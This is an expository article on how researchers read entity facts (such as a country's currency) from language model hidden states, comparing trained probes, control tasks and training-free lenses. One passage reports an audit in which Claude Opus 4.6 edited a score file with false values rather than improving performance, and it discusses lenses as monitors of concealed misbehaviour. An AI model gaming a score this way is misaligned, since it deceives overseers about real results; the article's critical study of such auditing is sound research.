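# Training-free readouts of entity attributes from language models, and whether avoiding training keeps the readout from supplying the answer

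## What a readout is, and what in it can be trained

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers try to turn those numbers back into statements to find out what the model has stored about the world. An entity-attribute readout is a procedure that takes the numbers the model computes at an entity's name, such as "Japan", and returns a fact about that entity, such as that its currency is the yen. Many readouts are small classifiers that researchers train on examples with known answers. Others are called "training-free" because they reuse what the model already contains: its weights, averages of its internal numbers, its derivatives, or its ability to answer a prompt. These save the work of collecting examples. They also seem easier to trust, on the assumption that a procedure cannot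 supply answers it was not trained on.

### Triples, hidden states and the unembedding matrix

Facts of this sort consist of an entity, a relation and an attribute, as in (Japan, currency, yen) or (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). Many papers call the entity the "subject" and the attribute the "object". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, collected example pairs for 47 relations, including country to currency, which covers thirty countries. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, and Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, later ran tests on the same relation. Country to currency is a convenient running example because these papers tested quite different readouts on the same currencies.

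To see what a readout works on, follow the word "Japan" through a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of d numbers. In GPT-J, a 2021 model on which Hernandez and colleagues did most of their work, d is 4,096. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-J has 28), and each layer adds something to it. One component, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Another, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms what is already at the position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard update as

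h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the vector once attention has made its contribution. They leave out a rescaling step for simplicity. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state.

In the early layers, the hidden state at "Japan" encodes little more than the token itself, and later layers add information about the country. Hernandez and colleagues, summarising earlier work, describe a process of enrichment in which the state at "Miles Davis" encodes that he played the trumpet, where he was born and other facts by about halfway through the layers. When a name has several tokens, researchers usually take the state at the last one ("States" in "United States"), because information about the entity accumulates there.

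The unembedding matrix, W_U, comes after the model's last layer and has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies it with the final hidden state to give each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. After "The currency of Japan is the", the row for "yen" should produce the highest score. The model uses this matrix only at the end, but a researcher can also apply it to a hidden state from a middle layer.

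### The readout and its adjustable parts

A readout for a relation is a function that takes a hidden state and returns an attribute. Some readouts pick from a fixed list of currencies, some rank the whole vocabulary, and some produce free text.

A trained probe typically computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W has one row per currency and b is a list of offsets. The researcher supplies hidden states labelled with their attributes (Japan: yen), and gradient descent adjusts W and b in small steps to reduce the error until the outputs match the labels. With twenty currencies and 4,096 dimensions, the probe has about 82,000 adjustable numbers but at most thirty labelled countries to learn from. A linear classifier with that much freedom can almost always sort thirty points into any groups, even random ones. A good score on the training countries therefore means very little, so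 researchers test on countries they have held back. But if Japan is held back and no other country in the set uses the yen, the probe cannot answer "yen" because no training example has that label.

Besides setting W and b, a researcher has to choose which layer and token position to read, how to word any prompt, which answers to allow and how high a score must be to count. The researcher can tune these choices against known answers, just as gradient descent can tune a matrix.

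### Four meanings of "training-free"

In their discussion of earlier work, Hernandez and colleagues note that a probe can overstate the information a network encodes if the classifier learns to solve the task by itself. Their readout, the attribute lens, is a linear map that they build from the model's derivative on a few example prompts. They write that it differs from probing by "avoiding the introduction of a training process entirely". Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the same advantage for Patchscopes, a method that inserts the hidden state into a separate prompt and takes the model's continuation as the answer. They write that Patchscopes "does not require training", whereas probes "need to be trained" and someone must fix the range of answers beforehand.

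Yet Ghandeharioun and colleagues list the attribute lens among the methods that need training data. The two teams disagree about whether the method involves training, but each is right given what it means by "training."

"Training-free" can describe a readout in four senses, and a method can satisfy one but fail another. It may mean that nobody used gradient descent to fit the readout, that the readout contains no numbers estimated from data, or that no attribute labels went into it. The most demanding sense, in practice, is that nobody chose the layer, prompt or threshold by looking at the score.

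A readout can be built without gradient descent and still depend on labels. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes as "optimization-free" a probe that subtracts the average hidden state of false statements from the average for true ones and scores new statements along the resulting direction. A similar probe for currency would subtract the average hidden state of countries that do not use the euro from the average for those that do. The researcher must know which countries use the euro before taking either average, and the direction consists of 4,096 numbers estimated from those labelled groups.

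Trained lenses are the reverse case, because they involve a great deal of training but no attribute labels. In this literature, a lens is a readout that maps an intermediate hidden state onto the whole vocabulary. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, fit theirs by gradient descent on a large scale. They use the model's own final output as the target, so nobody has to supply labels such as the yen for Japan.

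A method can also estimate millions of numbers without labels or gradient descent. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how a small change in a hidden state would shift the model's final hidden states, averaged over a thousand prompts of general text. The result is a d-by-d matrix for each layer, which would have nearly 17 million entries at GPT-J's width. Computing the matrix takes derivatives, but the method doesn't use them to optimize towards a target. Pettyjohn and colleagues class both this lens and Patchscopes as training-free.

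Patchscopes has no parameters to fit when the same model produces and reads the hidden state. Its weakness is the scoring. The hidden state can be inserted at any layer of the second prompt, and in the attribute experiments Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted an answer as right if any of those layers yielded a text containing the correct attribute. For GPT-J, this allows up to 28 attempts at each country and uses the label afterwards to choose which one to keep, while the probe in the same comparison had one guess.

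Of the four conditions, the attribute lens meets only the one about gradient descent. Hernandez and colleagues estimated its matrix from eight examples per relation, and each example's prompt included the correct attributes of the other seven. They chose the layer for each relation by grid search and tuned one scaling constant per model. These choices are legitimate, but they mean that "entirely" is accurate for little beyond the absence of fitting by gradient descent.

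Some layer has to be read, so choosing by score should be restricted rather than banned. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), a study of language models for DNA, shows one way to do this. It reports the best result over a grid of readouts only to show how much the choice matters. To actually select a readout, it uses a held-out tenth of the training data, and it uses the test data only for the final figure.

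A readout can also get help that none of the four conditions rules out. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) presents a "training-free instrument" called the Sign Lens, which compares the pattern of plus and minus signs in a hidden state with stored patterns for every vocabulary token. To recover one exact answer, it ranks a list of candidates supplied with the task, because searching the open vocabulary does not reliably find the right token. A list of twenty currencies raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in tens of thousands to one in twenty, even though it contains no labels pairing Japan with the yen.

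Current usage is looser still. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) counts even linear probes among the training-free techniques that take little compute, and reserves "training" for fitting a large network to many hidden states. The most useful broad definition is probably that a training-free readout optimises no parameters on attribute labels. This excludes ordinary probes but includes everything else described so far, from subtracted averages to lenses fitted on the model's own output. It does not specify how much information a readout has available.

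### Where a right answer can come from

Suppose a readout returns "yen" for the hidden state at "Japan". The natural explanation is that the model encoded the currency in that state and the readout decoded it. But the readout may instead have learned the link from Japan to yen from a researcher's labels, in which case it has learned the task. Or it may have had the link before anyone applied it, perhaps because it is itself a language model trained on text about Japan, in which case it supplies the answer. In either of these last two cases, the hidden state only has to identify the country, and a state from an early layer can do that.

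Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised the worry about labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asking whether a high score shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, "or has the probe just learned the task?" *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a high score from a network that had learned nothing. The study tested Pythia-6.9B, a model with published snapshots from throughout its training, on a task that asks which of the people named in a sentence receives something. A probe reached an accuracy of 0.928 on the snapshot from before training began. The weights were still random, so the network had no knowledge of sentences for the probe to find. The probe could use only its labels and whatever trace of the input survived a pass through the random weights.

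Li and colleagues raise the corresponding doubt about readouts that put a hidden state into words. These readouts use two models, which may be copies of each other. The decoder model describes a hidden state taken from the target model. A correct description may reflect something the target model computed, or it may equally reflect the target model's input text, completed with facts from the decoder's own weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues themselves concede part of this. The computation after the state is inserted into the decoder can add information, so a correct answer may contain information that the inserted state did not.

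If the decoder produces "yen" without getting it from the hidden state, it would be false to say that the hidden state at this layer contained Japan's currency. The readout would still show that the model encodes the currency somewhere if the target and decoder are the same model, but with a different decoder it would not support even that claim. The attribute lens and the Jacobian lens have a similar problem, because both get their matrices from the model's later layers, which might hold the link from country to currency.

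Using no labels removes one source of wrong inferences, but prior knowledge can still cause them, and the remark about avoiding training does not address that.

A mistake about where a readout's answer came from matters little when the model goes on to write the same answer. It matters more when researchers use the readout to claim that a model knows something its output does not show, because they then have no output to check the claim against. Hernandez and colleagues propose the attribute lens for this purpose, to identify cases where a model states a falsehood that contradicts its own knowledge. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens to look for concealed misbehaviour in the company's Claude models. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was given the task of improving a system's performance score and edited the score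 file instead. As it wrote the false values, the lens returned the word "manipulation". Anthropic takes this as evidence of the model's intentions. But if the lens would return that word for any passage in which somebody alters a score file, it has only described the passage, and the auditor could have learned as much by reading it.

Anthropic's researchers also intervene on the model. In one experiment they replaced its internal pattern for "France" with the pattern for "China" and asked four questions. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. This kind of intervention tests whether the model uses what the lens has located. A correct readout, trained or not, cannot establish that by itself, because a hidden state can carry information that no later step of the computation uses, as Barez and colleagues point out for probes.

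## A trained probe tested on random labels

The usual complaint about a trained probe is that it may learn the link from Japan to the yen from its training labels. The best-known way to measure how easily this happens, from Hewitt and Liang, is to also train the probe on random labels and check how well it learns them.

### The size of a probe

The simplest trained probe answers a yes-or-no question. To decide whether a country uses the euro, a logistic probe computes

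p(euro | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is one offset. The function σ turns any number into a probability. For GPT-J, w and b come to 4,097 adjustable numbers.

A small neural-network probe adds a step in the middle:

p(currency | h) = softmax(W₂ g(W₁ h))

W₁ turns the hidden state into a list of m numbers (the hidden units), g replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₂ turns the result into one score per currency. This is an MLP, like the one inside each transformer layer, and it can pick up combinations of features that a linear probe misses. With m = 1,000, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the probe has about 4.1 million weights at GPT-J's width.

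Labelled entities are much scarcer than that, even outside the thirty countries. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) assembled larger sets, including 866 people and 1,312 companies, and trained their probe on four-fifths of each. For a model of width 4,096, the probe has about 4.2 million parameters, and the people set provides fewer than 700 training examples.

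These counts show only that a probe could memorise its training set. Training may lead it to learn a simple rule instead.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang studied grammar rather than facts. Their probes took vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers, and predicted the part of speech of each word in a standard English corpus, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one random tag, drawn at roughly the tags' real frequencies. If they assigned "cat" the tag for a past-tense verb, every "cat" in the training and test data had that tag, whatever the sentence.

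A language model could not have learned these random pairings from text, so the probe has to learn them from the labels. If a word never occurs in the training sentences, the probe can only guess its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, so a selective probe does well on the real tags and badly on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
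|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes scored almost the same on the real tags, but the large MLP also learned nearly all the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar, because a probe that can memorise a tag for almost every word doesn't need grammatical information from ELMo.

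The linear probe memorised less than the MLP, but it still got 71.2% of the random tags right. Later papers tend to cite only the first of these results. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, cite Hewitt and Liang for the view that linear probes are simple enough to read a state without learning the task. The 2019 experiment supports only the claim that linear probes memorise less than MLPs do. Mehrafarin and Konstas also run their own control tasks, which is safer than relying on the citation.

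Cutting the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 12 points on the random tags and barely changed it on the real ones. The smaller probe can still learn the regularities behind part of speech, but it has too little capacity for thousands of arbitrary pairings. Training on fewer sentences also helped, because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a rule than to learn a list. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular remedy at the time, but it lowered the MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

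Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on in the sentence's grammar. For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

### From words to entities

One can apply the same idea to currencies by assigning each country a fixed random currency and collecting several sentences about each country, some for training and some for testing. An MLP with 4.1 million weights and thirty countries to tell apart should get nearly all the currencies right, both random and real, so selectivity would be close to zero whether or not the language model encodes any currencies.

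Shrinking the probe helps less with currencies than with parts of speech. Parts of speech follow rules, and a small probe learns a rule more easily than a list. But few rules link a country to its currency (nothing about Japan implies the word "yen"), so a true list of currencies is almost as arbitrary as a shuffled one.

A better remedy for entities is to split them so that no country appears in both training and testing. Memorising that Japan's currency is the yen then doesn't help a probe, because Japan is not in the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas apply the same principle to questions by never scoring a probe on hidden states from a question it trained on. With such a split, the random-label control has no benefit from memorisation to detect. No probe can predict a randomly assigned currency for an unseen country, so all probes score at chance on the control, including those that memorise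 easily.

Even with a split by entity, an ordinary probe cannot answer "yen" for Japan if Japan is held out and no country in the training set uses the yen. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this by training a linear map from the hidden state at the end of the entity's name to a vector that points in the same direction as the unembedding matrix's row for the answer's first token. To score the probe, they rank every token in the vocabulary by how closely its row matches that vector's direction. The probe can then return an answer it never saw in training, provided that the map generalizes to held-out entities.

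They tested five language models on five kinds of entity and 42 relations. They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right token comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. At the best layer, the average over models was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. No test entity had appeared in training, so memorised names cannot explain these scores.

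A probe can still infer the answer from a name it has not memorised. If it has seen many Italians in training, it can learn that surnames like Rossi and Bianchi go with Italy, and will then correctly label an unseen person named Ferrari as Italian, even if the model has stored nothing about that person. Similarly, if a hidden state encodes that Senegal is in West Africa, the probe can guess that its currency is the CFA franc, which several of its neighbours use.

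The layer-0 scores show the size of this effect. Layer 0 is the token's entry in the embedding table, before the transformer has done any computation. On people, the probe averages 0.44 there and 0.69 at the best layer. On programming languages, it averages about 0.45 and 0.55. Some of the layer-0 score comes from frequent answers, which a probe can favour without using the name. Ravfogel and colleagues break down the results by relation for one model. For people, gender and country of birth were among the easier relations, and religion and occupation were among the harder. Guessing from names would produce roughly this order, though the model may also have learned people's countries better than their religions.

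Stored facts may not account for all of the rise from 0.44 at layer 0 to 0.69. At layer 0 the probe reads only the last token of the name, which may be a fragment of a surname. By the middle layers, attention has brought in the rest, and some of the improvement could come from the complete name being a better clue. Testing made-up people with realistic names would help separate the two explanations, since the model has no facts about them to retrieve. If the probe placed an invented person named Ferrari in Italy as confidently as a real one, its prediction would be based on the name rather than on stored facts.

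Ravfogel and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the subjects' names gave no clue to their attributes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 4,096 invented subjects, with a randomly assigned attribute for each relation, then fitted a linear readout on some subjects and tested it on others. The readout was nearly perfect on the held-out subjects when the transformer could adjust its embeddings and they had enough dimensions. When the embeddings were frozen at their random starting values, accuracy fell to chance. The probe had no labels for the held-out subjects and no pattern to exploit, so the link between subject and attribute must have come from the model. This reverses the control task by having the model learn the random pairings. It makes a strong case for a trained probe, but it depends on controlling what the model learned, which nobody can do for a fact such as Japan's currency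 in a language model that has already been trained.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Random labels and entity splits both change what the probe has to learn. Another check keeps the probe's task the same but replaces the network with an untrained copy. *Learning to Read Out* reports a score of 0.928 for Pythia-6.9B in this check.

The task is indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", and the right continuation is "Jane". A logistic probe reads the final hidden state and classifies the recipient as the first or second person named, so guessing scores 0.5. The 2,000 prompts use 22 first names, and each pair of names appears with the roles assigned both ways. The two versions contain the same words, so the recipient can be identified only from word order, not from word counts.

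The study doesn't explain how a network with random weights can pass this test. A plausible explanation is that even random attention mixes the earlier tokens into the last position, and the mixture depends on word order. With thousands of dimensions, some direction will happen to track the order of the names, and the labels let the probe find it. The split also helps the probe because individual names recur in training and testing, even though pairs of names do not.

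The random-label check would not have detected this. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56 on the same set of tasks, so nothing suggests the probe was fitting noise. The order of the names was recoverable from the hidden state, as it is from the sentence, and the probe learned from the labels how to use it.

The study scored the model's own readout by whether the unembedding matrix ranked the recipient's name above the giver's. That score rose only later in training and reached 1.00 by the end. The probe also ended at 1.00, but it started at 0.928, so a researcher who had only the probe would conclude that the model had the ability before training began.

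For subject-verb agreement, the check shows that the probe picked up something the model learned in training, before the model's output showed it. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe for the subject's number scored 0.60 at initialisation and 0.93 by step 512 of 143,000, when the model's preference for the right verb was still at 0.50. By step 2,000 both had reached 1.00.

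When asked which of two numbers is greater, the fully trained model prefers the right one 63% of the time, while a probe on its hidden state is right almost every time. But a probe on the model before training already scored 0.86. According to the study, the probe probably learned a value for each number from its token, because individual numbers appear in both the training and test sets even though pairs don't. The study therefore doesn't conclude that the model encodes the comparison. The same problem arises with memorised entities such as Japan and France.

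Hewitt and Liang had run a similar baseline, and their result shows why one check is not enough. They fed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained recurrent network and trained a linear probe on the output. The probe scored 96.3% on parts of speech, close to the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6, against 31.4 for ELMo. The probe on the untrained network probably reached its accuracy by recognising individual words. Accuracy alone would have suggested that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing.

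### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the whole effort to keep probes weak. They define probing as estimating how much information a representation R carries about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) never overestimates H(T) − H(T | R), and a better probe gets closer to the true value. On this view, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however large the probe is. Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is then "a false dichotomy".

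This is mathematically correct, provided the researcher measures the loss on enough fresh data, but the next step in the same paper makes it unhelpful for entities. A network computes its representation from the sentence, so the representation cannot contain more information about anything than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different representations, which is a mild assumption, it contains exactly as much. For example, the hidden state for "Japan" identifies the country, and the country determines the currency, so the state carries full information about the currency. The same is true at every layer, in an untrained network, and of the printed word "Japan", so a perfect probe would score the same on all of them.

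Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that, given perfect probes, probing can teach us about language but nothing about the representations. They suggest that researchers should instead study how easily a probe can extract the information, which related work treats as usable information. But ease is only meaningful relative to a limited probe or a limited number of examples, so this proposal reintroduces the limits they wanted to remove.

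Their own experiments ran into such limits. They compared multilingual BERT, a 2018 model that represents words in context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs and kept the best. BERT appeared to carry more information about parts of speech than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In several, it appeared to carry less, which their theory rules out. They attributed this to limited training data. With a finite set of labels, even a deliberately powerful probe's result depends on both what information the representation contains and how easily the probe can learn to extract it.

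Their second complaint is about the control tasks. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label each word had in training, so selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, even though memorising is a real part of knowing a language. It is an even larger part of knowing which currency each country uses. But the complaint doesn't distinguish memorising by the model from memorising by the probe, and selectivity penalises only the probe's. If the model has memorised that Japan uses the yen, a probe that memorises poorly can still find that fact, as long as the model stores it in a form the probe can read.

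Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original question within the same mathematics. They write the probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true probabilities p. A low loss, they argue, can come from a rich representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, so the two explanations are distinct after all. This works only for comparisons. The last term is never negative, so a good fit cannot push the loss below H(T) − I(T; R), and a very low loss always means that the information is there. But if one layer gives a lower loss than another, the formula can't say whether it holds more information or was just easier to fit.

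Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that random labels and Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which removes information from the representation, are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe. They ranked over 10,000 probe settings by both criteria and report that the rankings highly agree, but the correlations are between 0.09 and 0.16, which seem too low to show agreement. They call these correlations strong because two versions of the same criterion, one using accuracy and one using loss, correlate about as weakly.

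### What random labels measure

The equivalence proof also assumes that control labels are independent of the representation. This assumption fails when each word always has the same random label, because a vector that identifies the word "cat" also determines the label assigned to "cat".

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared two probes on GPT-2, a 2019 model, with a prompting method that attaches no classifier. This method puts the sentence and the word in question into a prompt, places trainable vectors in front, and reads the answer from GPT-2's next-token prediction. They ran all three on real and random part-of-speech tags, once with the trained GPT-2 and once with random weights.

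| Readout | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Accuracy on random tags drops for all three readouts when the network changes, by 13 points for the linear probe and 67 for the tuned prompt, so it does not depend on the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan conclude that control tasks do not isolate what the probe has learned.

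They are right about the score, but the basic idea behind control tasks still holds. To get a random tag right, a readout has to recognise the word and then recall its tag. The representation helps with recognition, and a trained GPT-2 evidently makes words easier to recognise than a random one does. The readout can only learn the pairings from the labels, because GPT-2 was never trained on them. A high control score therefore still shows that the readout can learn arbitrary pairs from these hidden states. But it is not a reliable measure of the probe's capacity in general, and selectivity scores from two different networks are not directly comparable. Hewitt and Liang partly anticipated this when they explained the difference between ELMo's layers by how easily a probe could recognise words in each.

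The two main checks in the table also give conflicting rankings. The linear probe has the best selectivity of the three, with a gap of 41 points between real and random tags on the trained model, and the tuned prompt has the worst, with a gap of 20. But the tuned prompt does best on the untrained-network check, because on random weights it scores barely more than the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP gets almost half the tags right.

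Li, Cotterell and Sachan prefer the untrained network as a check. They call prompting model-free because it adds no separate probe, but they acknowledge that it still has parameters, since gradient descent fits the vectors in front of the prompt to the labels. They also suggest that the prompt may fail on an untrained GPT-2 because the tuned vectors work by steering the model's own layers, which produce noise without training. On a trained GPT-2, the prompt scores 74.48% on random tags, higher than either probe, which shows that it can learn arbitrary pairs. A low score on an untrained network is therefore weaker evidence for a readout that runs through the model's own layers than for a probe that sits outside them.

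## Projecting a hidden state onto the vocabulary

A readout that is not trained on labeled examples cannot get facts from them, such as that Japan uses the yen. The simplest readout of this kind, vocabulary projection, adds nothing to the model. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer, applies the model's own unembedding matrix as though the state came from the last layer, and ranks the tokens by score. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) called this method the logit lens, after the logits, which are the raw scores that the matrix produces.

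### Treating a middle layer as the last

To read the state at "Japan" in "The currency of Japan", a researcher runs the model on the prompt and saves the hidden state h_ℓ at that token after layer ℓ. The state then goes through the model's final normalisation, which rescales it to a standard size, and through the unembedding matrix and softmax as usual. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write this as

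p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

At the last layer, p_ℓ is the model's own prediction for the next token.

Suppose hidden states have three numbers instead of thousands, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the state at "Japan" is h = (1, 5, 7). A common normalisation divides a vector by the square root of its mean square. For h, the divisor is √((1 + 25 + 49) / 3) = 5, so norm(h) = (0.2, 1, 1.4). Each token's score is the dot product of norm(h) with the token's row of W_U. The row for "is" is (1, 0, 2), so its score is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 1.4 = 3.0.

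| Token | Row of W_U (invented) | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | (1, 0, 2) | 3.0 | 0.595 |
| yen | (0, 2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.219 |
| Tokyo | (2, 1, 0) | 1.4 | 0.120 |
| euro | (−1, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.066 |

"Yen" comes second, so it counts as a hit only if the researcher accepts the top two tokens rather than just the first.

Without the normalisation, the scores would be five times larger. Their order would stay the same, but "is" would get a probability of 0.993. Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor at this step, which can change the order. nostalgebraist left those factors out, but Kongmanee (2025) applies the model's whole final normalisation in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*.

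As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its hidden states at every layer without losing any information, and the projection would then return nonsense. But each layer of a transformer adds to the state instead of replacing it, so the coordinates tend to stay the same. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2, the projections sometimes began as nonsense, then became words of the right kind, and often came close to the final prediction well before the last of the 48 layers. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the intermediate projections included "enormous" and "massive".

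### The attributes rate

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used the projection to find out what a model encodes about an entity. For each of GPT-2 and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. At the last token of the entity's name, they projected the hidden state after every layer and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens. After layer 22 of GPT-J, the tokens for Joe Montana, an American football player, included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback".

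To score such lists automatically, they built a set of candidate attributes for each entity. They searched Wikipedia for 100 paragraphs, kept the 55 or so that contained the entity's exact name, and split them into tokens. They then removed duplicates, common words such as "the", and anything shorter than three characters, which left about 1,100 tokens per entity. If T is the set of top tokens and A_s is the candidate set for entity s, then

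attributes rate = |T ∩ A_s| / |T|

If 20 of the 50 top tokens are in the candidate set, the rate is 40%.

At the last token of the name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rate at the other tested positions, such as the end of the prompt. Fifty tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would score about 2%, but this baseline is too easy to beat because projections rank some words highly whatever the entity. Scoring Joe Montana's tokens against another athlete's candidate set would be a harder test.

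To test where the words came from, Geva and colleagues also zeroed what either the MLPs or attention added to the state at the name for ten layers in a row, then measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Zeroing the early MLPs cut the rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. The readout was identical in every run, so the drop must come from the hidden state. This is good evidence that the early MLPs supply most of the related words, but some of the drop may reflect general damage, because a state without ten layers of MLP output is unlike any the later layers received in training.

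The projection can have a high attributes rate and still miss the attribute a question asks for. To answer the question, the model has to use attention to bring the right attribute from the name to the end of the prompt. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's answer was the top token in attention's contribution at that position in at least one layer. This fell to 30% when Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name. In the projection of the entity's state, the same answer had an average rank of 999.5. A few very poor ranks could inflate that average, but it suggests that the top 50 tokens at "Japan" could mostly relate to Japan and still leave out the yen.

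### What remains to choose

Vocabulary projection is the strictest training-free method in this literature because the researcher runs no gradient descent, estimates no parameters and supplies no attribute labels. Pretraining does estimate the unembedding matrix, but not for the purpose of reading out attributes such as currency. The projection also can't search an untrained network for a direction that happens to predict the attribute, whereas the probe on Pythia-6.9B used labels to find one.

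Yet the unembedding matrix contains some knowledge. *Learning to Read Out* recovered word categories such as animals using probes on the matrix's rows alone, so the rows for related words have something in common. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors. Projecting the token vector for "Japan" could therefore return words like "Tokyo" before any layer has processed it.

Geva and colleagues measured this effect. Averaging the bare vectors for a name's tokens gave an attributes rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Using only the best-scoring token of each name gave 19.3% and 28.6%. The second baseline is generous because they chose the token after seeing the scores. Even so, it shows that resemblance between words could account for a sizeable part, but not all, of the nearly 50% rate in the upper layers.

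The researcher still has to choose the layer, the token position and the number of top tokens that count. A person or an automated method must also judge whether a token names an attribute, and that judgement can vary. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) uses the attributes rate but fills the candidate set with the 1,200 most frequent tokens in sentences about a keyword, after similar filtering. A rare but correct attribute could be in the Wikipedia set but not in this one, so rates from the two versions are not directly comparable.

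Searching over layers and positions makes hits more likely, but a control can measure by how much. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked whether Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer chat model, encodes an answer before it writes any reasoning. They counted a hit if the correct answer was the top token at any layer and position before the reasoning began. They then ran the same search for a plausible wrong answer, using the highest-ranked one when they had several.

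When the model correctly answered a question about a single fact, the projection found the right answer in 89% of cases and a wrong one in at most 5%. On questions that combine two facts, such as the currency of the country where a celebrity was born, it found the right answer in 39% of cases and a wrong one in at most 5%. In both cases, it found the right answer far too often for the search alone to explain. On puzzles about putting objects in order, it found the right answer in 7% of cases and a wrong one in at least 16%. Without the comparison with wrong answers, that 7% might have been mistaken for early signs of a solution.

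### Why a missing answer proves little

The unembedding matrix is used to predict the next word, and the word after "Japan" is rarely "yen". In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) projected the state at "Japan" in "The currency of Japan" using Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the late layers the top token was "is", as it was for "The capital of Japan". When Tuomi subtracted the state for the capital prompt from the state for the currency prompt, the shared prediction cancelled out and words like "denomination", "pegged" and "devalue" appeared.

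So the state did contain something about money that the plain projection did not show. It may have come from the word "currency" in the prompt rather than from anything the model stores about Japan. Currency names did not appear until one token later, in the difference between the states at "is", where the model was about to name a currency.

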